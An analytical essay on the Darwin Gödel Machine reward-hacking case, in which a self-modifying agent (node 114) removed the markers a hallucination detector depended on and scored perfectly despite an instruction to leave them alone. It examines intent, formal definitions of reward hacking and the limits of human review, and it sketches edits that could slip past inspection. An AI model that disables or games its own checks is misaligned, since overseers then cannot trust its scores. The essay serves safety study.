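Sakana AI used some of the strongest language in support of the view that the agent cheated. In its post, the company captions the code change as the agent "sabotaging the hallucination detection function" and calls for more work to prevent the model from "attempting to cheat in this way". Zhang and colleagues use neither word in their appendix, writing that the agent bypassed the detector. Three of the paper's five authors gave Sakana AI as an affiliation, so the two accounts come from much the same group. The post's wider audience may explain its stronger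 wording.

The news site The Decoder went further in *Sakana AI's Darwin-Gödel Machine evolves by rewriting its own code*, writing that the system "deliberately removed" the markers. "Deliberately" is The Decoder's own word. The best evidence for it is that the researchers had told the agents not to change the markers, but the article leaves this out.

With that instruction included, it is easy to argue that this was cheating. If an employee disabled a monitoring system after a manager had said to leave it alone, then collected a bonus for a clean record, most managers would call that cheating even without a confession.

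Some programmers drew the same conclusion on the discussion site Hacker News in early June 2025. Their thread, *A deep dive into self-improving AI and the Darwin-Gödel Machine*, took its title from a blog post by Richard Suwandi. One commenter quoted the post's statement that the DGM had "attempted to manipulate its reward function through deceptive practices". Readers who first learned of the episode from that passage saw it described as deception before they saw the evidence.

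In a Hacker News thread copied on the mirror site frontpage, a commenter called xianshou described the made-up test logs as textbook reward hacking. The commenter was more struck that the system, when asked to fix the problem, tried to disable the detection instead of ceasing to hallucinate, and called this "surprisingly sophisticated gaming of the evaluation framework". This argument depends on the order of events, since choosing a dishonest way to meet a request when an honest one was available is more impressive than stumbling on a high score.

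Another commenter, bob1029, predicted that researchers would keep patching tricks and the system would keep finding new ones "until the entire system is reduced to absurdity". He blamed "deceptive spirits" that he said control all such machines.

Readers reacted similarly in a Slashdot thread of 28 June 2025, *AI Improves At Improving Itself Using an Evolutionary Trick*. One asked whether the AI was rebelling against the researchers and how long it would take to get past the guardrails.

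The most popular reply was a satire about the sea walls of the Netherlands. It described seawater as a highly intelligent being that searches for cracks, concentrates its effort when it finds one, and hid for decades to prepare the great waves of the 1950s. Its serious point is that water under pressure finds every gap without wanting anything, so getting through a gap is weak evidence of a plan.

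A third reader thought the analogy was bad because neither water nor the laws of physics evolve, and nothing selects the more successful waves. The DGM does select agents by score, and it relies on a language model that, unlike the sea, can read an instruction and act against it. The satire is a better criticism of the word "rebelling" than of the claim that something in the system adapted to the test.

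### A fault in the test

An unnamed commenter on Hacker News asked why the researchers would feed logs produced by the agent into the reward at all. The commenter suggested letting the agent work, then running the benchmark on its final code change outside the agent's sandbox. If the score also had to reward behaviour along the way, such as tool use, the researchers could watch from outside the sandbox which processes the agent started.

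The commenter admitted not having read the paper, and half of the proposal describes how the DGM already scored its agents in the main experiments. The misunderstanding is understandable, because Suwandi, like Sakana AI, presented the made-up test log as manipulation of the reward, which makes it sound as if the log counted toward the score. The suggestion to watch the agent's processes from outside does apply to the experiment on made-up tool use, where the detector depended on a log that the agent's own program wrote.

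One Slashdot reader put the complaint more harshly, calling it embarrassing that the researchers had let the system they were studying change how it was studied, and dismissing the work as sensationalism. Another thought the method very good but saw the same weakness, saying that it depends on a "good and ungameable evaluation function".

On the Hacker News thread, kevinventullo argued that if a system games your metric, your metric is bad, and that in Darwinian evolution there is no difference between gaming the system and developing a useful trait. By that reasoning, node 114 would belong in the same class as node 24, whose better file editor raised scores on SWE-bench. Both changes earned points, and only the researchers' purposes, which are not part of the selection formula, make node 24's change an improvement and node 114's a hack.

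A commenter called drdeca replied that the episode shows that the metric is imperfect, but that we want the machine to do what we mean, and it may not be feasible to specify that perfectly. This weakens the criticism of the researchers, since few people would blame them for lacking a perfect metric. It does not answer the commenter who had asked about the logs, because that commenter had pointed out one particular flaw and suggested a way to avoid it.

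Several people proposed changing the tests along with the agents. A commenter, yubblegum, wrote that the evaluator must evolve too, and cited Danny Hillis's research from the early 1990s. Hillis used simulated evolution to find efficient procedures for sorting numbers, and let the test cases evolve as well, like parasites that exploit a host's weak spots. A procedure that handled only familiar cases would soon meet cases it got wrong. Another commenter, sdl, pointed to later work in reinforcement learning that applies the same principle to training environments.

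The thread's most detailed alternative came from chriswarbo, who recommended PowerPlay, a later framework by Schmidhuber. PowerPlay searches for a pair, consisting of a new problem and a modified version of the solver. It switches to the modified version only under these conditions:

1. The current solver cannot solve the new problem.
2. The modified solver can.
3. The modified solver can also still solve every problem that led to an earlier switch, which the system keeps in a list.

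The list of solved problems grows with the solver, so there is no single score to maximize. The third condition also stops the system from gaining a new skill by losing an old one. According to chriswarbo, designers could steer PowerPlay by starting it off with benchmarks they care about.

Neither idea would automatically have stopped node 114. A harder set of test cases catches a program that gives wrong answers, and PowerPlay's list catches a program that can no longer solve earlier problems. Both work only if the system can tell whether a program has solved a problem. Node 114 interfered with that check by changing the records the detector relied on.

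Another commenter, gitaarik, argued that if people have to curate the test environment, a self-improving system can improve only as far as that environment allows. This reason for evolving the tests is unrelated to cheating, and it is also why Zhang and colleagues propose evolving the tasks.

University of Cambridge researchers have since built the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which the evaluators evolve along with the agents. *The Red Queen hypothesis*, published on 21 July 2026, describes tests on scientific papers, with writers and reviewers, and on olympiad-level mathematical proofs, with provers and graders. The paper writers' acceptance rates were 1.78 to 1.86 times higher, and the graders' accuracy against known correct answers was 9% higher.

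The acceptance rates come from a panel of AI judges, so an AI writer could raise them by learning what such judges like. The graders' result is harder to raise this way because it depends on correct answers. The researchers seem aware of the difference, since they keep the system anchored to reliable checks, some of which have to stay fixed even when the evaluators evolve.

A few commenters blame the language model rather than the agent's program or the score. One wrote on Hacker News that a model can't really tell a tool call from a log of one, because the two look virtually identical as text. The same person had seen Claude 4, a later model than the one in the DGM, make this mistake when its context already held many tests and tool calls. A Slashdot reader complained that the DGM improves only the agent and never the model, where the reader thought the real problem lay. Blaming the model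 explains the made-up test logs better than it explains node 114, which changed the program's record-keeping rather than what Claude wrote in a reply.

### A warning about self-improving systems

Zhang and colleagues warn in general terms that if a benchmark leaves out qualities such as safety, the self-improvement loop could amplify misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what people want, over successive generations. They are confident that their own work was never unsafe but say that scaled-up versions could be.

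The technology writer Matthew Hutson covered the DGM for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum in June 2025. In the extracts that Slashdot published, he writes that evolutionary search and self-improvement each raise safety concerns, and that the concern is greatest when a system combines them, because agents might become impossible to interpret or stop following human directives. He mentions the hack in only one sentence, in parentheses, after noting that the run partly eased the problem of made-up tool use.

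Hutson also interviewed Zhang, who said the team had been surprised that the coding agent could write such complicated code by itself. This worried a Slashdot reader, who wrote that code should be simple and that all complex code has hidden, complex bugs. The objection challenges the authors' confidence in traceability, since a saved change is useful only if somebody can understand it.

The blog flyingpenguin's *Darwin AI Ward* gives the angriest version of the warning. Its author cites Mary Wollstonecraft, the eighteenth-century philosopher, for the principle that progress needs independent checks, and argues that Sakana AI has built a system that is both experimenter and subject, judge and defendant. The blogger writes that a real fisher who catches nothing starves, however good he thinks he is, while the DGM can convince itself that it has caught fish by generating fake fishing logs. The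 blogger sees such failures as the predictable result of a system without external accountability.

The fishing analogy fairly describes an agent misled by its own made-up test results, but not the main experiments as a whole, where the agents did not judge their own success. The blogger's charge fits the run on made-up tool use better, because an agent's own records affected its score in that run.

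On Hacker News, one reader wondered whether anyone could show that such a system complies with the European Union's AI Act, since the developer would have to prove that it won't evolve into something problematic. A commenter proposed a superior evaluator that would halt the evolution if the next version was too likely to be more intelligent than the evaluator, along with smaller switches inside the loop that would look for particular kinds of bad behaviour. The commenter conceded that a self-improving system would sooner or later break out, and would rely on better-behaved systems to hunt it down. Zhang and colleagues mention a similar but simpler idea, in which one part of the system can evaluate and halt the rest but cannot be modified by it.

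*Darwin Godel Machine*, a lesson in an online course on AI agents written in or after March 2026, puts node 114's edit in a category that AI companies' safety frameworks call undermining safeguards. The lesson traces the danger to the move from proof to evidence. Schmidhuber's machine would fail by never finding a change it could prove useful, while the DGM fails by accepting changes that fool the test. The lesson therefore treats the integrity of the evaluator as the central safety property.

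Mindplex's magazine article *The AI That Rewrites Its Own Soul* (5 May 2026) describes the hack as a "digital heist" in which the agent removed the security camera. It concludes that as AI systems become more autonomous, they may find shortcuts around the spirit of human instructions.

### Errors in the retellings

Some of these accounts contain claims that conflict with the paper or go beyond it.

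| Source | Claim | Zhang and colleagues' account |
|---|---|---|
| *Darwin Godel Machine* lesson | The agent discovered that the scoring pipeline searched its responses for markers | They hid the checking functions and report no such discovery |
| *Darwin Godel Machine* lesson | The authors restored the markers and added a separate check that the agent could not edit | They report neither step |
| Mindplex | The agent deleted secret logging code | The agent's own code contained the markers, and its new version still logged tool calls |
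| The Decoder | The archive keeps the best-performing agents | The archive keeps every agent that runs and can still edit code |
| Hutson, on Slashdot | The agents had no access to an operating system | The agents had a command line inside a sandbox, but could not modify the computer hosting it |
| xianshou, on Hacker News | The fake logs emerged from self-modification | Claude tends to invent tool use when its context is very long |

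The lesson's claim about a discovery changes the story most. If the agent had investigated the scoring and then disabled it, there would be little left to argue about. The paper documents the edit and its effect on the score but records no such investigation. The lesson's author may have reasoned backwards from the result, assuming that an edit which defeats a detector must come from someone who understands the detector.

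The claim about a repair is also misleading, because it suggests that the researchers closed the gap and tested the new arrangement. But Sakana AI wrote that preventing this kind of cheating still needs more work. The error may come from a passage on how to make a self-improving system keep its original principles, where Zhang and colleagues mention making part of the system unmodifiable as an option worth exploring.

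One exercise in the lesson sends students to Section 5 of the paper for the reward-hacking case study, but that section is the general safety discussion, and the hack is described in Appendix H. The lesson's practice program includes an option that lets a simulated agent inflate its score by editing a scoring function. Node 114 instead changed the records that the scoring functions read, so a student who learns only to block access to the scoring code would not prevent that kind of hack.

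Because of its mistake about secrecy, Mindplex similarly advises researchers to create hidden evaluation functions. Zhang and colleagues had already hidden theirs, which made hacking less frequent but did not stop node 114.

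## Whether the agent set out to defeat the detector

Node 114's edit disabled the detector, but that does not tell us why the edit came about. One of the models may have worked out that a check relied on the markers and removed them to raise the score (aim). Or it may have reorganised the logging code for some other reason and broken the detector by mistake (accident). The cause may also lie mostly in the search, which made about 150 agents and gave the top score to one whose edit happened to disable the detector (selection).

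Selection explains why an edit stood out once it existed, but not why a model wrote it. It could have happened whether the model meant to defeat the detector or did so by accident.

"The agent" also covers two models, since in the main experiments o1 wrote the ticket and Claude carried it out. If this run worked the same way and the ticket specified structured records in place of the markers, Claude may only have been following instructions. If the ticket called for better logging in general, Claude itself chose to drop the markers.

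Neither model could have learned from the run that removing markers raises the score. The DGM doesn't change its models' weights, so a rewarded trick can't become a habit as it can in reinforcement learning. The prompt that Zhang and colleagues print for the main SWE-bench experiments gives o1 one agent's code and the log of one failed attempt, with no list of earlier edits that had raised scores. Any aim of defeating the detector therefore had to come from habits the models already had, or from what they could work out from the instructions, code and logs they were given.

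### What the code comment shows

The comment in node 114's code describes the change as replacing text markers with a structured format, so whoever wrote it knew the markers were being removed. This rules out the most innocent explanation, that a model deleted them without noticing.

The comment includes no reason for the switch and no mention of a score or a detector. Comments often describe what code does without explaining why, and a language model writes them the same way it writes code, by producing text that fits the context. A note about a new format would fit these lines whatever the reason for the switch. Claude may also have copied the phrase from o1's ticket.

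A model that wanted to hide its purpose could also have written this comment. If the comment had mentioned avoiding a hallucination check, that would have been strong evidence that the agent set out to defeat the detector. The lack of such a mention is only weak evidence that it did not, because nobody has measured how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet states such a purpose in a comment when it has one.

The rest of the edit looks slightly more like an honest change to the logging than an attempt to defeat the detector. Deleting the marker lines would have been enough to disable the detector, but the edit rebuilt the record of each tool call in a new format, which earned no points. The new format could have been camouflage, but that explanation would fit any edit that looks tidy.

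An honest motive is also plausible. A model reading the logs might have concluded that Claude was copying the text labels and replaced them to prevent the copying, though Claude could copy the new labels just as easily. Proposals about logging were normal in this run, as node 96's early edits show.

### The broken instruction

The best evidence that the agents set out to defeat the detector is that the researchers had told them to leave the markers alone. How much this proves depends on the wording of the instruction, which differs between the two published accounts. Zhang and colleagues write that the agents were told not to *change* the markers, while Sakana AI writes that they were explicitly told not to *remove* them.

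The difference matters because the edit removed the lines that used the markers but left their definitions alone. A model told not to change the markers could have read the instruction literally and concluded that the edit complied, but that reading was not available to a model told not to remove them.

It is also unclear which model received the instruction. If only o1 received it, Claude may have carried out the ticket without being told that the markers were off limits. If only Claude received it, Claude may have had a ticket for a new format and an instruction protecting the old one, and followed the ticket. In both cases the system as a whole broke the rule, but this could have happened without either model trying to defeat a check.

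On the other hand, telling a programmer to leave certain lines unchanged suggests that something outside the file depends on them. A model trying to raise its score could have taken the instruction as a clue, along with the names of the markers and the task of stopping made-up tool calls.

### Hidden and visible checking functions

Because the researchers hid the checking functions in this run, a model trying to defeat the detector would have had to guess how it worked. The obvious guess is that the markers count as proof of honest tool use, and a model that believed this would expect removing them to lower its score.

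If a model had not seen the code, it could only have learned from the logs that markers in Claude's own text lowered the score. Zhang and colleagues write that the DGM improved through "feedback from evaluation logs", but they do not specify whether those logs included the score or the reason for it. If o1 could see which passages had lowered an agent's score, it could have worked out the rule fairly easily.

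According to Sakana AI, the researchers "asked the DGM to optimize that score" to solve the problem. If the prompts used similar wording, a model that tried to raise the score was partly doing what it was asked, though it still broke the rule about the markers. Zhang and colleagues do not print the prompts for this run.

The Darwin Gödel Machine paper reports one comparison that suggests the agent set out to defeat the detector. Objective hacking happened more often when the models could see the checking functions. If every hack were an accident of tidying the code, seeing those functions should make little difference.

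The comparison has several weaknesses, including a lack of counts. Suppose the researchers had found six hacks among 150 agents with the functions visible and two among 150 with them hidden. A gap at least that large, in either direction, would arise by chance about 28% of the time even if hiding the functions made no difference. The real evidence would be weaker still if several hacking agents had inherited the trick from one parent.

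Making the detection functions visible may also have given the models more code to break. If the functions were among the files an agent could edit, a careless change to them could have raised the score by accident. A model that reads a check may also treat it as a specification, as a programmer does when writing code to pass a given set of tests. That model would be aiming at the score, but not necessarily trying to fool the people who wrote the check.

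Even if the comparison holds up, it is better evidence about the DGM in general than about node 114. It suggests that the models used the scoring code when they could read it, but they could not read it in the run that produced node 114.

In the main experiments, by contrast, Zhang and colleagues checked the logs and edits by hand and saw no sign that o1 had proposed edits with the answers built in, even though it could read SWE-bench's private tests. But they had prompted it to propose general improvements, so this is only mild evidence that the models left an available shortcut alone.

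### About 150 chances

Node 114 is less surprising given that it was selected from many edits. If one edit in a hundred removed the markers by accident, a run of 150 edits would have a 78% chance of containing at least one such edit. The chance is 53% at one in two hundred and 95% at one in fifty. Removing the markers is also likely to raise an agent's score, which puts it among the agents that researchers look at first. They would then see an agent with a suspiciously perfect score even if no model had tried to defeat the detector.

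Sakana AI's remark that the DGM removed the markers "in some cases" does little to change this. At an accident rate of 1% to 2%, a run of this length would produce one to three cases on average. Nobody outside the project knows the real rate, and it could be higher because so many proposals in this run concerned logging.

Selection played a smaller role here than in biological evolution, where a complex trait builds up over many generations because each small step helps. Node 114 was two edits away from the starting agent, so selection could have favoured at most its parent. It could have picked out a trick that appeared in one step, but not refined one.

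Node 114 probably defeated the detector by accident, and the scoring then singled it out, though the published evidence favours this explanation only modestly. The hidden checking functions and the complete new log both support it. The broken instruction is evidence against it, and would be stronger evidence if Zhang and colleagues had published the wording.

### Reward hacking without intent

Whether node 114 is a case of reward hacking does not depend on what the agent intended. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave what they call the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, which Zhang and colleagues cite when they compare objective hacking with reward hacking. The definition involves two ways of scoring behaviour: the true reward, which measures what the designers want, and the proxy, which is what they actually measure.

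The paper calls a rule for choosing actions a policy, and J(π) is the total reward that policy π can expect. Two reward functions are *hackable* if some pair of policies π and π′ satisfies both of these conditions:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

The two reward functions rank π and π′ in opposite orders. The paper's example is a cleaning robot whose owner values three rooms equally but asks it to clean only the attic. Cleaning the attic beats cleaning the bedroom and kitchen by 1 to 0 under the request, but loses by 1 to 2 under the owner's real wishes.

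An agent in the DGM counts as a policy, since its program and Claude together determine what it does at each step. The proxy is the hallucination score, and the true reward is how well the agent avoids made-up tool calls.

| Pair | Ranking by the proxy | Ranking by the real goal |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning robot | Attic above bedroom and kitchen (1 to 0) | Bedroom and kitchen above attic (2 to 1) |
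| DGM agents | Node 114 above node 96 (2.0 to 1.67) | Node 96 above node 114, by the researchers' account |

The reversal makes the hallucination score hackable, regardless of what o1 or Claude intended. Skalse and colleagues also define optimising without reference to intent, as running any search that produces a series of candidates and tends to move towards a higher proxy reward. They assume nothing about the path the search takes. The DGM's search fits this definition.

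Their opening examples include both deliberate and unintended gaming. Universities have knowingly rejected their best-qualified applicants to look more selective. An electronic circuit designed by simulated evolution picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead of generating its own. The circuit's behavior can be explained without supposing that it wanted to cheat, and under the selection explanation, the same is true of node 114.

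The comparison with node 96 is necessary because the definition requires a strict reversal. Node 114 also scored higher than most other agents in the run, but if it invented tool calls exactly as often as the starting agent, those two would tie on the real goal, which is not a reversal. The case therefore depends on node 96 being better than node 114 on the real goal. Zhang and colleagues say it was, but they don't report how often the agents invented calls, and if node 96's filter only cleaned up the log, these two might tie as well.

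Skalse and colleagues also prove that scores are normally hackable. If the comparison includes every possible policy, even those that choose actions at random, a proxy avoids hackability only if it is constant or ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does. A finite set of policies always allows some useful proxy that avoids hackability. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this second result by adding the condition that the policies' patterns of behaviour must not all lie along a single line. The DGM's archive is finite, but its designers had to choose the score before they knew which agents would be in it.

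Node 114 might not count as reward hacking under the competing definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), which uses a base policy for comparison, such as typical human driving in a traffic simulation. A proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy does. Node 114 reached the maximum score, so its true reward would be compared with that of a base such as the starting agent. Its edit gives no clear reason to expect more made-up calls than before, and if the rate stayed the same, node 114 did not hack its reward in this sense.

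*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. The two definitions could classify node 114 differently, but neither requires knowing what a model intended.

### What would settle it

The most direct evidence would be o1's proposal for node 114. In the main experiments, o1 had to summarise the agent's log, list possible improvements, choose one, suggest how to build it, and write the ticket. Only the last two parts of its answer went to Claude, so the full answer could contain reasons that never reached the code. It may be among the model outputs linked from Zhang and colleagues' code repository. They also promise in the paper to release the prompts, which should show the wording of the instruction and which model received it.

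| Content of the records for node 114 | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|
| o1 proposes structured records to catch or prevent made-up calls | Accident |
| o1 connects the markers with a check or a score and proposes removing them | Aim, on o1's part |
| o1 asks for something else, and Claude discusses the check before dropping the markers | Aim, on Claude's part |
| o1 asks for something else, and Claude drops the markers without comment | Accident, but only weakly |

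Like the code comment, the proposal would be limited as evidence, because a model's stated reason may not be what produced its answer. OpenAI also hides o1's reasoning from its customers, so the records can contain only the final answer. Still, a proposal written before the edit, with the alternatives listed, would be much better evidence of the edit's origin than two lines of comment.

An experiment could measure how often the markers disappear by accident, which the records of a single edit cannot show. The researchers could repeat the run with a score that ignores the markers, for example by counting Claude's real tool requests from outside the agent's program. The agent's code would still write the markers, and the instruction to leave them alone would stay. Removing them would no longer raise the score, so the removals that still occurred would give the accident rate.

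This control needs one refinement. In the original run, the models could not see how the score worked, so a model might remove the markers in the control run as well, wrongly believing that this would help. The researchers would therefore have to tell the models, truthfully, that the markers do not affect the score. They could then compare three conditions:

| Condition | What the models know | What the removal rate measures |
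|---|---|---|
| Control | The markers do not affect the score | Accident alone |
| Original set-up | The markers must stay, and the checking functions are hidden | Accident plus any aim based on guesswork |
| Visible check | The markers must stay, and the checking functions are readable | Accident plus any aim based on the code |

The researchers should count every edit that drops the markers, including those in agents that score badly or fail to run. If they counted only the edits in high-scoring agents, selection would distort the comparison again.

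The researchers could do this without running the whole DGM. They could start from node 114's parent each time, ask o1 for a proposal, and let Claude carry it out. The edits would vary because both models' output is partly random. About 375 edits per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the removal rate from 2% to 6% at the usual significance threshold. That is more edits than the original run made, but the researchers could skip the benchmark tests, which probably account for most of the cost.

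If the markers disappeared about as often in the control as in the original set-up, the edit at node 114 would look accidental. If they almost never disappeared in the control, intent would be the better explanation. The third condition would supply the counts missing from the researchers' remark about visible checking functions. But the experiment would need the original versions of o1 and Claude, which their makers may no longer offer, and newer models may behave too differently to explain an edit from this run.

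## How the authors found the hack, and what inspecting the lineage can miss

Zhang and colleagues write that they "observed objective hacking" and print node 114's edit. Sakana AI says the archive's record of every change "allows us to quickly catch such undesirable behaviors". Neither the company nor the researchers explain who looked, when or why.

The researchers found the hack before 29 May 2025, when the first preprint described it. They were probably looking for something like it. They report that agents hacked more often when the checking functions were visible, so they must also have run the experiment that way and found hacks. If that run came first, they knew what to expect when they read node 114's code. They had also told the agents not to change the markers, which suggests that they had foreseen this trick or already seen it.

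The authors come closest to describing a method in their safety section, where they write that they "actively monitor agent performance and code changes" and that the archive preserves the history for review. They do not say how often they did this or whether anyone read every change. They describe only one check more fully, a manual search for built-in answers in the main experiments.

### A reconstruction of the inspection

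The steps below are a reconstruction based on what the DGM saves. The researchers do not describe their procedure.

1. Start with the tree of agents. Zhang and colleagues print one for this run, in which each node's colour shows its hallucination score and lines connect parents to children. Node 114 stands out because it has the maximum score.
2. Follow the lines back to node 0. Only one agent lies between node 114 and the start.
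3. Read the saved change at each step and ask how it could have raised the score. The second change alters only how the program records tool calls, which is a strange way to get a perfect result.
4. Compare the change with the checking functions, which depend on the markers that the new program no longer writes.
5. Open the agent's logs for its three tasks and look for made-up tool calls in any format. A made-up call in a task that earned full marks would prove the score wrong.

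The fourth step is enough to expose the broken detector, but only the fifth can show whether Claude went on inventing tool calls.

The authors may have worked in a different order. Someone reading node 114's logs would soon have noticed that the markers were missing, and could then have used the lineage to find the edit responsible. In either order, something other than the lineage probably made them suspicious, such as the perfect score or the odd-looking logs. Someone has to suspect a result before a saved history can help explain it.

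Once researchers have found a hack, they can also use the lineage to find every agent descended from the one that cheated, then check or discard the whole branch. Programmers use version control in the same way to trace a faulty change. Node 114 probably had no descendants, because its perfect score would have barred it from becoming a parent.

### What outsiders can check

Zhang and colleagues have published the DGM's code with a link to a folder that they say contains all the model output logs "from the experiments shown in the paper". These should include the logs from the run on made-up tool use, which is in the paper. But the repository's README does not mention that run by name, so a reader would have to search the folder to confirm that its logs are there.

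In their reproducibility statement, Zhang and colleagues promise to release the model outputs, the evaluation code, and the complete lineage of self-modifications, with the code changes, prompts and settings. The code changes matter most for this kind of inspection. If they were missing, a patient reader could probably rebuild them from the model outputs, because Claude edits files by issuing commands, which should appear in the logs of its editing sessions.

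The paper includes the changes that led to the best agents on SWE-bench and Polyglot. For the run on made-up tool use, it includes only the second of node 114's two changes and none of those that led to node 96. From the paper alone, readers can confirm that node 114 disabled the detector, but they have to rely on the researchers' statement that node 96 did not.

### Why this hack was easy to catch

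Sakana AI writes that the researchers "easily detected" the problem, and the details support this. A perfect score is suspicious, particularly when the fault is a habit of the underlying model and the agent is only two edits away from the initial one. The second edit is only 23 lines long, and both its deleted lines and its comment refer to the markers, which the researchers had added themselves.

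A text search for the markers' names in all the saved changes would have found this edit, whatever the agent had scored, without the researchers having to read much code. Such a search could run automatically after every self-modification and takes almost no compute. But it only finds tricks that involve the markers, so the researchers would have to guess beforehand what a hack would look like.

### Hacks that inspection could miss

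A hack with a lower score would be harder to notice. Suppose an agent had removed the markers, as node 114 did, but Claude had failed to use a tool in a conversation on one of the three tasks. If each point was all or nothing and the tool-use check still worked, that agent would have scored 5 of the 6 points, or 1.67, the same as node 96. No one could have told from the scores alone that one agent had cheated and the other had honestly improved. The cheating agent could also have become a parent and passed the trick on before anyone looked.

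Some edits could defeat the detector without touching the markers. For instance, an agent could add a line to its prompt telling Claude to summarise tool results in its own words instead of copying from the log. A reviewer would probably approve the edit, since summaries are shorter and easier to read. But Claude would probably describe made-up test runs in its own words too, without the markers. The saved change would show the new line in the prompt, but not its effect on the score.

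An edit can also be both a real improvement and a hack. Claude tends to invent tool calls when its context is very long, so shortening old log entries is a sensible remedy. If the shortening also cut off the markers, Claude would have fewer examples of them to copy. The score would then rise both because Claude invented fewer calls and because the detector missed some of the rest. A reviewer could understand every line of this change and still not know how much of the gain was real. Measuring that would require running the agent with another way of detecting invented calls.

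Changes longer than node 114's are harder to judge. Zhang and colleagues also print the edit that produced node 6 in the main experiments, which gave the file editor finer controls. It lengthened two files by a total of 339 lines, more than half of them tests. One new function, meant to block careless edits, compares the first three and last three lines of a file before and after an edit, and rejects the edit if either group has changed too much. This would often stop an agent from adding a function at the end of a file, a common edit, even though the check looks sensible.

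The benchmark gives some protection against ordinary bugs like the one in node 6, because they make an agent solve fewer tasks. It gives none against a flaw that raises the score, so the reviewers were the only defence in the run on made-up tool use.

The number of changes can also limit how carefully people review them. The run made about 150 agents. A reviewer would have had about 3,500 changed lines to read if every edit had been as short as node 114's, and more than 50,000 if every edit had been as long as node 6's. A small team could read 3,500 lines in a few days, but would probably skim 50,000.

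Later experiments are larger. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the DGM so that agents can also rewrite the procedure that proposes changes. Its main comparison outside coding ran five methods five times each, for 100 iterations per run, which could produce up to 2,500 new agents. At ten minutes per change, one person would need more than 400 hours to read them all.

### The unknown miss rate

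Nobody has measured how many hacks this kind of inspection misses. The researchers know only about the hacks that inspection caught, so finding one doesn't show whether there were others.

The judgement that node 96 scored 1.67 "without objective hacking" has the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues report no separate measurement, so they seem to have reached it by inspecting the agent's changes and logs. It may well be right, but a reviewer looking for missing markers might find them in place and not ask whether node 96's filter removes invented calls before Claude reads them.

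To measure how often reviewers miss hacks, the researchers could write some edits that raise the score dishonestly, mix them with the agent's own edits, and give the whole collection to reviewers who don't know which are which. If the reviewers caught all of 20 planted hacks, the researchers could be 95% confident that reviewers miss fewer than about 14% of hacks of that kind. The miss rate could be different for hacks that the search finds, because people who write hacks for a test may not think of the same ones.

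A method that takes less work uses two independent reviewers. If one finds six hacks, the other finds five, and three are on both lists, a standard estimate of the total is 6 × 5 / 3 = 10. Together the reviewers have found eight, so about two remain. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from repeated trapping. Here the estimate would probably be too low, because both reviewers are likely to miss a well-hidden hack.

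### The general safety statements

Both published accounts summarize the reviews' findings in reassuring terms. Zhang and colleagues report "no evidence of harmful or malicious behavior" and write that the self-modifications have been "primarily focused on improving coding capabilities". Sakana AI goes further and describes modifications "focused solely on improving coding capabilities".

Sakana AI's version cannot be true of all the experiments, because in the run on made-up tool use even the honest edits had a different purpose. The company was not concealing the hack, since it describes the marker removal a few paragraphs later in the same post. It probably had the main experiments in mind when it wrote "solely".

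The paper's wording is easier to defend. "Primarily" leaves room for exceptions, and an agent that spoils its own test score inside a sandbox has not harmed anyone. Whether the edit was malicious depends on intent, and the evidence for that is weak. But the researchers don't describe how thoroughly they searched, so it is hard to judge how much their claim of "no evidence" shows.

The accounts also describe human involvement differently. Sakana AI writes that all self-modifications and evaluations took place "under human supervision". In their list of future work, Zhang and colleagues write that the DGM evaluates its proposed changes "without any human intervention". Both can be true if people watched the run but did not approve individual changes. That kind of supervision can catch a hack, but only after the DGM has scored the agent and perhaps used it as a parent.

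Sakana AI concedes that prevention needs more work. Better inspection alone would not prevent bad edits, because it finds them after a model has written them.

### How later systems review changes

Designers of later self-improving systems have tried several ways of checking changes earlier. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026), the prompt for each self-modification tells the agent to make exactly one focused change to as few components as possible, and not to modify tests, evaluation code or the records of a run. Small changes are easier to read, and the ban on modifying run records would nearly cover node 114's edit. But the ban is an instruction in a prompt, and the DGM's agents also had an instruction about the markers, which did not prevent that edit.

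*ModularRSI* (2026) has a language model review each change before the system keeps it. The reviewer sees the proposed edit, its stated purpose and summaries of the agent's attempts at tasks, but not the score. It must find a concrete causal link between the edit and a failure in those attempts, and it must reject edits tailored to particular tasks. Node 114's edit might have failed this review, since it isn't obvious why a new log format would stop Claude from inventing tool calls.

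Hiding the score prevents the reviewer from accepting a bad edit because it scored well, but it also means an implausibly high score can't serve as a warning sign. The prompt also addresses the reviewer as the editor that just made the change, so the model may repeat its mistakes when it reviews its own work.

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a self-improving research agent in which a large gain serves as a warning. A core that the agent cannot edit limits each change to 12 files, compares the new version with the old one on two sets of tasks, and holds any gain above 0.3 for a person to review. Node 114 scored 1.0 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the DGM had used this rule, it would have held node 114 for review unless its parent had already scored at least 0.7 (1.4 on the original scale).

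The rule would not catch a hack that raised the score in small steps. It has also had little practical testing, because the system tried only once to adopt a set of lessons it had written for itself, and the core rejected that attempt because of its cost. Ganesan acknowledges that the other checks have limits too. Agents exploited lenient scoring programs four times, usually within a single iteration. In one fully automatic run, an agent wrote a score that pointed in the wrong direction, and none of the checks caught it.

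Another approach is to measure cheating directly instead of looking for it in the code. An earlier version of the work in *SpecBench* (2026) compared scores that coding agents could see with scores on realistic tasks that they could not. Across thousands of attempts, 73.8% of the optimisations on a benchmark of graphics-chip code and 46.8% on a benchmark of algorithm problems improved only the visible score. Some of these were probably bad luck or overfitting rather than tricks. Still, the method gives a rate, and it works even when nobody can understand the agent's code.

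In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) apply a similar test to AIDE², a self-improving system that rewrites an AI research agent and keeps a new version only if it beats the current best on scores the agent cannot see. In an eight-day run, it proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The researchers then tested three versions of the agent on 38 cases from an unfamiliar kind of task, writing code for graphics chips. They counted a case as reward hacking when the code's gain in an isolated speed test did not carry over to real model training. The rate fell from 55% (21 cases) for the first agent to 39% for a middle version and 32% (12 cases) for the last.

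This is encouraging, but the researchers could not identify which rewrites caused the fall. Only seven accepted changes separate the last agent from the first, far fewer than someone reviewing the DGM would have to check, but Srikanth and colleagues still describe the resulting agents as "complex and difficult to interpret".

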